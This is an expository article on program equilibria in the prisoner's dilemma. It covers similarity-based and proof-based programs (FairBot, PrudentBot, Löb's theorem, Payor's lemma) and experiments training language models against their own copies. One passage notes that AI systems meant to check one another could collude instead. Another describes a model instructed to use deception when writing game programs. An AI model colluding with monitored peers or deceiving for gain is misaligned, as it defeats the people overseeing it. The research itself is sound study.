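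The players are in equilibrium if they submit the same threshold above 0 and up to 1, or if both thresholds are 0 or lower, in which case they always defect. Two players with thresholds of 1/2 have identical programs and each cooperates half the time, but because their noise is independent, they take different actions in half of all games. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest threshold they can sustain in the standard game is the middle of the curve, so even in the best equilibrium each cooperates only half the time and expects 1.5.

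Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting too. Any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can be limited to the values 0 and 1, but it may have little to do with similarity. For example, suppose the target in the standard game is for the first player always to cooperate and the second to cooperate two thirds of the time. Their construction assigns a difference of 0 to the two unlike programs that play this outcome, and a difference of 1 to two copies of the first player's program.

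Their uniqueness theorem excludes such measures. It requires that

- the game is symmetric, and each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does;
- the measure treats the two players alike;
- no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does;
- a player can look as different as possible from her opponent while still playing any strategy she likes, so a large difference reveals nothing about what she will do.

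Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than her opponent could gain by submitting a copy of her opponent's program.

The theorem guarantees equal payoffs but not cooperation. The requirement about fixed amounts is also strict, since a two-player prisoner's dilemma meets it only if T + S = R + P. The standard game meets it because both sums are 3. The high-temptation game doesn't, and neither does a game with Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where T + S is 5 and R + P is 4.

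Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether programs could learn to use similarity by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where joint cooperation was worth −1 to each player and joint defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised doing well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents, and 26 of those pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across the 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the uniqueness theorem. The networks cooperated almost fully after practising, but then lost much of that cooperation while adjusting to each other.

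Language models also respond to being told how similar they are to their opponent, though not always for good reasons. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that the effect varies greatly between models, and that this kind of cooperation becomes very difficult with more than two players. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity score, but that it made little difference whether the comparison behind the score was meaningful or arbitrary.

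### How much the players need to know

Duclaux and colleagues examine players who know something about each other's programs but can't read them in full. They first prove that if each player can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to her opponent, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are the Nash equilibria of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only joint defection. Two players might submit identical programs and still have no reason to cooperate, because neither could tell if the other had submitted a different one.

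They then gave their eight programs partial information about how their opponents behave, measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. For programs that required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was joint defection at a level of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed a level of 0.14, and programs that required certainty needed full information. When the information was about the programs' text instead, those that required 50 per cent confidence needed a level of only 0.07.

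Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation here as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could collude instead. A program equilibrium that is efficient for the players may therefore be bad for everyone else.

Players can also sustain cooperation without reading programs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove one theorem for four arrangements: playing the game repeatedly, showing players one another's records, letting them delegate their moves to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts for payments to one another that depend on their actions. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each arrangement has a subgame perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing her plan at any later stage.

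The theorem also covers partial cooperation. In the twenty-player game, if eight players cooperate and twelve defect, all twenty do better than under universal defection, so any of the four arrangements can sustain that outcome. For example, a mediator could make the first eight players cooperate and the other twelve defect if all twenty delegated to it, and make everyone who delegated defect if any player did not delegate.

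Tewolde points out that language models may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. He and his colleagues tested six models on four games, including the standard game, and scored the results from 0 for universal defection to 1 for cooperation. The models averaged 0.072 with no arrangement, 0.587 with repetition, 0.695 with a mediator and 0.801 with contracts. They averaged 0.321 when they could see their partners' recent records, and 0.227 when they could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.

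## Proofs that a group of programs all cooperate

The copy-matching program defects against any program with different text, and programs that run one another become hard to manage in groups of more than two. A program can instead look for a mathematical proof that the others will cooperate. Andrew Critch and James Payor used this idea to prove that every program in a group cooperates, even if no two have the same text. Their proofs are short, but the conditions are easy to misread, and the guarantee no longer holds if a single member always defects.

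### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Any program's text can be coded as a number, so the axioms are enough to prove claims such as "this program cooperates when it reads that one". Logicians write ⊢ X when Peano Arithmetic proves X, and □X for the statement that such a proof exists. Since □X is itself a statement about numbers, Peano Arithmetic can reason about it too. Two rules govern this reasoning:

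- Necessitation: if ⊢ X, then ⊢ □X.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).

Löb's theorem is the main tool that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use to study programs that prove things about each other. It can be written in one line:

If ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

The statement □X → X means that if X has a proof, then X is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this statement only when it can also prove X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where X is "0 = 1". In that case □X → X amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so if the axioms proved their own consistency, they would also prove that 0 = 1.

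To prove Löb's theorem, assume that ⊢ □X → X. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X", or □L → X. Peano Arithmetic then proves each of these in turn:

1. □L → □(□L → X), because L is equivalent to □L → X.
2. □L → (□□L → □X), by distributivity.
3. □L → □□L, because whatever has a proof provably has one.
4. □L → □X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → X, from line 4 and the assumption.
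6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, by necessitation.
8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

### Two programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues use the name FairBot for a program that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on the other's, and it looks consistent either for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates".

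1. The programs' texts imply that □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A and B.

The proof doesn't require the programs to be identical. Barasz and colleagues point out that they can be written in different programming languages and can even look for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

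If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. In the standard game, no program can get more than 2 against FairBot, and two FairBots get 2 each, so they form a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it never defects against a cooperator and so seems more generous than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem both do. The two players share a decision procedure, receive the same information and act alike, yet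 they get 1 each.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against a constant defector because no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. Peano Arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent system proves everything. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot and with its own copies while defecting against unconditional cooperators.

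### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot can't be run as described, because its search never ends if there is no proof that the other program cooperates, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A practical version checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to this version, because each step of the argument combines proofs into longer ones that might exceed the limit.

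Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes these lengths into account. It implies that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if k is large enough. The two programs can also have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

Setting the limit on proof length too low can change the outcome. Two FairBots that could read only ten characters of proof would find nothing and defect. Critch and colleagues observe that with the same limit, the mirror-image program cooperates with a program that always defects, because the obvious proof doesn't fit in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

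Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited programs with suitable parameters. Critch and colleagues think this is promising but are not sure that existing results in logic are strong enough to prove it for every program in the family that includes FairBot and PrudentBot.

### Payor's lemma

FairBot's rule extends to larger groups. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates, and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that all the others do. A proof of E would then make everyone cooperate, so □E → E. By Löb's theorem, E follows.

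In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch reaches the same conclusion with a lemma due to Payor:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma in everyday terms by taking x to be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x means that the group has verified that it will cooperate, and □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. By the lemma, a group will cooperate if it provably cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness.

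The proof takes six lines.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, then any statement of the form "if …, then x" is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time, so it doesn't need the self-referring sentence L or the principle that any provable statement can be proved to be provable. It uses only necessitation and distributivity, so the lemma also holds in many logics other than provability logic. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) gives a version for statements that are only probable, although its author later called the post's framing somewhat confused.

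*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes □x as belief, □x → x as the reliability of that belief, and □(□x → x) as trust, or belief in reliability. By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief. Payor's lemma starts from a proof that trust implies x.

### The group theorem

Critch's theorem is about three agents, A, B and C. The letter A also stands for the statement that agent A cooperates, and likewise for B and C, so E is "A and B and C". Each agent has its own proof system, which includes Peano Arithmetic and may have further axioms. Write □_A X if A's system proves X, and □_E X if all three systems do. The theorem has three conditions:

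- ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- ⊢ □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- ⊢ □_C(□_E E → E) → C

In words, each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of E acceptable to all three would be enough to make everyone cooperate. To derive E, suppose all three systems prove □_E E → E. By the three conditions, A, B and C are then all true, and so is E. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so

⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E.

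This is the assumption of Payor's lemma, with E in place of x and □_E in place of □. Necessitation and distributivity hold for □_E because they hold for each of the three systems. The lemma gives ⊢ E, so everyone cooperates.

The same proof works for any number of agents. If all the players in the twenty-player game submitted programs that met the corresponding conditions, each would get $57. Critch estimates that the proof is about a third as long as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

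The lemma shortens the proof but doesn't lead to new outcomes. Löb's theorem makes □(□E → E) equivalent to □E. So if all the agents use the same proof system and can search without limit, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove □E → E acts the same as one that cooperates exactly when it can prove E. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) presents five related ways for programs to cooperate, but he then added a note that they might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

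### What the conditions leave out

Each of Critch's conditions requires an agent to cooperate in certain circumstances but never requires it to defect, so a program that always cooperates meets any of them. Three such programs therefore meet the theorem's conditions and do all cooperate, but any of them would get the worst possible payoff among defectors.

To be safe from exploitation, an agent must also cooperate *only* if it finds the required proof. In the discussion below Critch's post, Payor proved that a two-player rule of this kind is safe. Under his rule, A cooperates exactly when □(□A → B), meaning that A can prove that if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates. Suppose A cooperates. Then □(□A → B) is true, and so provably true. Since this is enough for A to cooperate, A's cooperation is also provable, which gives □A and then □□A. By distributivity, □(□A → B) implies □□A → □B,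 so B provably cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, then B cooperates.

The two-way version of the group rule is also safe if all the agents use the same sound proof system. An agent that cooperates has proved □E → E. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves E, so everyone cooperates.

One commenter pointed out an odd consequence of the rule: an agent would cooperate if it could prove that no proof of E exists. An "if …, then …" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the agent would also have proved □E → E, which would lead it to cooperate. Another commenter thought this property was self-destructive and that no agent would want to build it into itself.

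The reply was that an agent can never prove that E has no proof. If its system proved this, it would also prove □E → E, and then, by Löb's theorem, E itself. No consistent system can prove both E and that E has no proof. Someone outside the system may be able to see that E has no proof, for instance because one member always defects, but the agents can't use this fact.

This reply depends on all the agents using the same system. Suppose B always defects, and A's system is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, while the other two systems are plain Peano Arithmetic. Since B provably defects, Peano Arithmetic could prove E only if it were inconsistent. A's system therefore proves that E has no proof acceptable to all three. The implication □_E E → E then follows trivially, so A cooperates with a defector, even under the two-way rule. Critch's theorem allows the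 agents to have different proof systems because it shows only that they cooperate when they all meet his conditions.

The worry also applies when proofs have a maximum length. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it finds a long proof of the statement "if E has a short proof, then E is true". If its limit for long proofs is high enough, it can prove that E has no short proof by checking every short candidate, which proves the statement, so it will cooperate with a constant defector. When a commenter asked about limited versions, Critch replied with a conjecture involving short, medium and long proofs, but said he had not yet worked out the calculations precisely.

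### A constant defector in the group

Suppose A and B follow the two-way rule, C always defects, and all the proofs are in Peano Arithmetic. A cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove E. But C provably defects, so E is provably false. A and B therefore both defect.

In a three-player version of Hofstadter's game, with pairwise payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, A and B would do better by cooperating even if C defects. If all three defect, they get $2 each. If only C defects, A and B get $3 each and C gets $10. With twenty players, one constant defector leads the other nineteen to defect and get $19 each, when they would get $54 each if all nineteen cooperated.

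However, this severity makes cooperation by everyone an equilibrium. If all twenty players submit the two-way rule, nobody gains by switching to defection, because everyone else would defect too and the player who switched would get $19 instead of $57.

Critch's theorem gives no information about partial cooperation. If C is a defector, the theorem's condition fails and nothing follows about A and B. Under the one-way conditions, A and B might be unconditional cooperators, who get $3 each here, or followers of the two-way rule, who get $2.

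A and B could solve the problem by leaving C out of their definition of F. If F means "A and B both cooperate", and each of them cooperates when it can prove □F → F, then by Payor's lemma both cooperate whatever C does. But whoever writes the programs must know in advance which players to include.

### Requiring only enough cooperators

A more flexible rule would require a minimum number of cooperators without naming them. In the twenty-player game, cooperators do better than they would if everyone defected, if there are at least eight of them. Let N be the statement "at least eight players cooperate", and consider a program that cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves □N → N.

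Payor's lemma shows that if at least eight players submit programs with this rule, all of those programs cooperate. If □(□N → N) is true, every program with the rule cooperates, and since there are at least eight of them, N is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication, □(□N → N) → N, from the programs' code, so the lemma gives ⊢ N. It follows that ⊢ □N → N, which is the condition under which each program cooperates.

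A player who follows the rule also never gets less than her security level of $19. If she cooperates, Löb's theorem implies that N is provable, so at least eight players cooperate and she gets at least $21. If she defects, she gets at least $19.

If all twenty players submit the rule, though, they are not in equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets $95 instead of $57, because the other nineteen still cooperate. Eight followers and twelve constant defectors form a program equilibrium. If one follower switches to defecting, the other seven defect too and she loses $2. A defector who joins the group alone also ends up with less. The followers have no incentive to leave only because all eight are needed to reach the threshold.

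Followers with different thresholds can also fail to cooperate when they would all gain from it. Suppose seven programs require at least eight cooperators, four require at least twelve, and the other nine always defect. There can be at most eleven cooperators, so the four defect. That leaves only the seven as possible cooperators, fewer than the eight they require, so they defect too. All eleven get $19, but each would have got $30 if all eleven had cooperated.

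These results assume unlimited proof searches. They also cover only groups in which each player who doesn't follow the rule either always defects or always cooperates. They don't determine what threshold to use or who should be in the group.

In some games, players conflict over which group to form. Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, considers three pirates dividing a treasure. Any two of them can gain by stealing the third's share, even if proof-searching programs play for them. Mennen thinks it may be fair to require only that a solution be efficient and that no single player can gain by leaving it, without also requiring it to withstand alliances.

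### Agents that compare payoffs

FairBot and Critch's agents ignore payoffs. One commenter on Critch's post disliked this feature of the Löbian method and wanted agents that cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

An earlier proof-based agent comes closer to this. It has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and therefore whether a search for a proof will succeed. The agent first checks whether its proof system S proves that it will *not* take some action. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it looks for a proof of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is u" for each action, and takes the action with the highest u.

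Suppose two identical agents of this kind play the standard game. Since both players run the same function, S proves that if the function returns "cooperate", the payoff is 2, and that if it returns "defect", the payoff is 1. S must not also prove something misleading, such as "if I cooperate, my payoff is 0". Together with the correct statement, this would imply that the agent doesn't cooperate. But if S proved that the agent doesn't cooperate, the agent would cooperate at once, making the proved statement false. So if S proves only true statements, the agent finds the payoffs 2 and 1, and cooperates.

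The first step also answers Schwarz's complaint that functional decision theorists suppose something mathematically false when they consider an act that the theory doesn't recommend. S can never prove that the agent won't take such an act, so supposing that the agent takes it doesn't make every payoff equally provable.

The agent's inventor said that the result held only for identical agents and that other cases still had no good solution. The proof needs both players to run the same function, because otherwise the payoff may depend on something that S can't determine. The inventor tried to show that the agent would fail against an opponent that cooperates if it can prove that the two will act alike, but a reader found a mistake in the argument. Later versions dropped the first step and replaced the oracle with provability logic, which a computer can decide, but this logic can rarely describe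 real opponents.

### Different programs that cooperate

FairBot does not have to work out how an opponent's action varies with its own, and can cooperate with programs quite unlike itself. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered four designs:

- FairBot.
- A program that cooperates if it can prove that *if* it cooperates, the other program does too.
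- A version of PrudentBot.
- Oesterheld's simulating program, with its small probability ε of cooperating outright.

He proved that any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium, provided that ε is not too high and PrudentBot accounts for it. The copy-matching program is incompatible with all four.

When FairBot meets the simulating program, for example, let X be "the simulating program cooperates". If X has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. This gives □X → X, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof, so both programs cooperate. The second program on the list doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because it only has to prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program does too, which is true by the simulating program's design.

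The simulating program cooperates with probability ε even against a constant defector, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the other program defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, for instance, a θ of 0.95 is low enough. With a θ of 0.96, PrudentBot always defects, and the simulating program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time.

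People who write such programs independently therefore don't need to agree on the program's text, or even on a general approach. But Oesterheld's theorem is about the two-player prisoner's dilemma. He notes that none of these approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

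## What happens when the shared procedure is learned

A language model learns its decision procedure in training rather than having it written out by programmers, as FairBot does. Training repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Copies of the trained model have the same parameters, so they share a procedure, but whether it leads them to cooperate depends on the training.

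Copies of a language model can act differently even when they read the same prompt, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, the copies share a probability of cooperating rather than an action. Training can raise or lower this probability, depending on how the training method scores a change.

### Two ways to score a change

Suppose two copies play the standard game and each cooperates with probability p. One kind of training compares what each copy would get if both adopted a change. Each copy's expected payoff is 1 + p, so a small increase in p helps both, and training raises p until both always cooperate.

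The other kind compares what one copy would get by changing its behaviour while the other copy's behaviour stays the same. If one copy cooperates with probability x and the other with probability p, the first expects 1 − x + 2p, so it gains by lowering x. But both copies use the same parameters, so the adjustment also lowers p. After many such adjustments both copies always defect, and each gets 1.

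The table gives the rate at which a copy's expected payoff rises as the probability of cooperating increases.

| | Both copies change | One copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard game** | 1 | −1 |
| **High-temptation game** | 4 − 6p | −1 − 3p |

In the high-temptation game, training that scores a change in both copies settles at p = 2/3, the best common strategy. Training that treats the other copy as fixed again leads to joint defection, because −1 − 3p is always negative. The two columns differ by the benefit a copy gets when the other cooperates more.

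Scoring one copy's change against the others' current behaviour is the comparison causal decision theory makes, although the model itself needn't reason that way. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, also scores changes this way.

### Training Kimi against its own copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment on how this kind of training affects the language model Kimi K2.6. Each of the 32 prompts described a single prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same prompt. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone cooperator lost 1, and a lone defector gained 2 in half of the prompts and 10 in the other half. The version with a gain of 2 is the standard game with 1 subtracted from every payoff.

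Kimi reliably recognised the game even though the prompts didn't use words such as "prisoner" or "defect". Some prompts were about rival shopkeepers or fishing boats. In others, Kimi had to write a haiku, and its score depended only on whether the haiku mentioned a river.

At each training step, the model produced 16 responses to each prompt. A response's score was its average payoff against the other 15, much as each of Hofstadter's friends played one move against all the others. Training then made responses more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

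Suppose k of the 16 responses cooperate and a lone defector gains 2. Over its 15 games, a cooperator totals (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17 and a defector totals 2k. A defector therefore averages 17/15, or about 1.13, more per game than a cooperator in every mixed group. If 15 responses cooperate and one defects, the cooperators average 0.87 each and the defector averages 2. Training reinforces the defection, even though the defection lowers the group's average from 1 to 0.94. If all 16 responses take the same action, they score the same and training changes nothing.

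The model converged on defection after 70 steps. In the published examples for the shopkeepers' prompt, it kept its price high both at first and at step 35, reasoning that its copy would match its choice. By step 70, it defected, reasoning that cutting the price was the dominant action and that it couldn't influence a simultaneous choice.

The change extended to questions about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions where evidential and causal decision theorists may disagree, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two changed the other way. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in such a game, the original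 model answered yes in none of 20 samples, and the trained model answered yes in 18.

The experimenters stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They chose a simple setting and a scoring method that would make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train models in games that resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. In more realistic settings with several agents, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker, and other training might easily override it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in those settings.

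### Was defecting the right answer?

Some readers thought that even functional decision theory would recommend defecting in this experiment. Once training subtracts the group's average, unanimous cooperation and unanimous defection both score 0, so a model that chose by these scores would have no reason to prefer unanimous cooperation. The reply was that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. This is correct, because defectors outscore cooperators in every mixed group with or without the subtraction. But it doesn't address the readers' objection, which was about what a model should do to get a high training score. That is a different game from the one in the prompt.

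An evidential decision theorist might also defect in the game as described. She knows that her copy has the same probability of cooperating as she does, but her action is evidence about what the copy will do only if she is unsure what that probability is. If she has measured it exactly, she should defect. If she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, her copy matches her with probability 2/3, which is below the 3/4 needed for cooperation in the standard game. She should cooperate only if she thinks the shared probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

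### Training that rewards cooperation

One remedy discussed below the post is to reinforce each response according to the players' total payoff. In the standard game, a copy that cooperates more loses 1 for every 2 that the other copy gains, so the total rises. In any symmetric game, scoring a change in one copy by the total payoff has the same effect as scoring the same change in both copies by one copy's payoff. The experimenters think AI companies probably do something like this when they train a model to work as a team of subagents.

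Another suggestion was to create many slightly altered versions of a model, let each version play only against its own copies, and keep the versions that earn the most. This method scores whole procedures instead of single actions, so it can favour cooperation.

Developers could also try to train the model to choose the policy it would most like all its copies to follow. In the standard game such a model would always cooperate, so the experiment's training would have no defections to reinforce. But the experimenters point out that this protection fails if a lone defector gains 4. The best common strategy is then to cooperate with probability 3/4, so some responses defect and training reinforces them. The experimenters suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers. If the model always followed the number it drew, training would have no variation in the model's own choices to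 reinforce.

### When all players receive the same payoff

Giving every copy the total payoff turns the prisoner's dilemma into a common-payoff game, in which all players always receive the same payoff. A common strategy is a local optimum if no small change that all the players make together would raise the payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that every local optimum in a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can improve the result by changing alone, even by a large amount.

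If one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action, the shared strategy isn't a local optimum. When every player moves a small probability δ onto that action, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to δ². If δ is small enough, nearly all of the effect comes from cases in which one player switches. Those cases raise the payoff on average, so the small change in strategy does too.

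The theorem also holds when different groups of players use different strategies, as long as players whom the game's symmetries can exchange use the same one. It holds approximately if the payoffs are nearly equal or the strategy is close to a local optimum.

This result doesn't apply to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where joint cooperation is the best common strategy but each player gains by defecting. If each player in the high-temptation game instead receives the sum of both payoffs, cooperating with probability 2/3 is an equilibrium. The sum then averages 14/3, and neither player can raise that average alone.

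They could still raise it to 6 if one always cooperated and the other always defected. Emmons and colleagues illustrate the same possibility with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same one. The best common strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing a coin, the other cannot raise that average by changing its strategy. But if one becomes slightly more likely to serve the passengers going to work, the other should always serve those going home.

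Emmons and colleagues prove that if a common strategy randomises, the players can improve on it by making small, different changes together, except in games with certain ties between payoffs. If the strategy doesn't randomise, small changes can't help, but large ones still might. Suppose ten robots get 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. The best common strategy is for all to choose a, because randomising would produce the better outcome at most 39 per cent of the time.

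The best common strategy often involves randomising. Emmons and colleagues generated common-payoff games with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions. The best common strategy they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on their size.

Requiring only some players to share a strategy can remove the need to randomise. *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes four radio stations at the corners of a square, each broadcasting either weather or music. Listeners at each corner receive their own station and the two next to it. A corner contributes 2 to the common payoff if its listeners can hear both kinds of programme, 1 if they can hear only weather and 0 if they can hear only music. If all four stations use the same strategy, each should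 play music with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the expected payoff is about 6.6. If only stations at opposite corners have to match, one pair can broadcast weather and the other music, for a payoff of 8. To do this, trained copies would need an input telling each one which pair it was in.

### Parameters that affect the other player

Players who each pursue their own payoff may also learn to cooperate if their parameters affect one another's behaviour. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study this with a continuous version of program games. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −B and B, and cooperates with probability

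pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and θⱼ is the other player's number. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's number. When γ is 0, the players' numbers affect only their own behaviour.

Each player repeatedly adjusts her own number in whichever direction raises her own payoff, a process called gradient ascent. When both numbers start near 0, both players cooperate about half the time. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players then move towards cooperation if γ is above

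γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

and towards defection if it is below. The formula assumes that the denominator is positive, which it always is in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the standard game, γ* = (3 + 1 − 2 − 0)/(2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = 1/2. Suppose a rise in a player's number increases her own probability of cooperating by a small amount d and the other player's by γd. She loses d from her own extra cooperation and gains 2γd from the other player's, so she benefits if γ is above 1/2. In the high-temptation game, the threshold is 5/7.

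The model includes both ways of scoring a change as special cases. With γ = 0, each player treats the other's behaviour as fixed. With γ = 1, the two probabilities are always equal, so a player who changes her own probability changes the other's by the same amount. Gradient ascent then leads as close to full cooperation as the limit B allows in the standard game, and to a cooperation probability of 2/3 in the high-temptation game. As with copy-matching programs, this result requires no premise that causal decision theorists reject.

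Cooperation may not be an equilibrium even when the coupling is above the threshold. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the numbers range from −5 to 5. If both players of the standard game choose 5, they almost always cooperate and expect nearly 2 each. But if one player switches to −5, she cooperates only 12 per cent of the time while the other still cooperates 88 per cent of the time, and her expected payoff rises to 2.64. Gradient ascent does not find this gain because it compares only small changes. Todorov and colleagues therefore test separately whether a player would gain from choosing any other number. They also found a case of weak coupling that fails this test.

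They then replaced the formula with a small neural network whose coupling could be learned. The networks reached high payoffs when the coupling started at 1.5. Networks that started with no response to either player's number did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though they could represent cooperation. All of these results are for two-player games played once and assume that players have full access to each other's parameters.

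### Language models that write programs

A language model has too many parameters for another model to read in this way, but it can write a short program for other models to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

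Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family as K2.6, then wrote programs to play against each other. The model received one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deception or exploitation, or maximise it using deception where that helped. Each pairing played ten contests of ten stages. At each stage, both sides wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs played ten rounds of a game.

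One game was the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs. In the other, the Coin Game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained 1 for taking a coin of her own colour and lost 2 whenever her opponent took a coin of that colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative programmers and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers displaced both types. All three types were the same model with the same parameters, so a different instruction was enough to produce lasting differences in behaviour.

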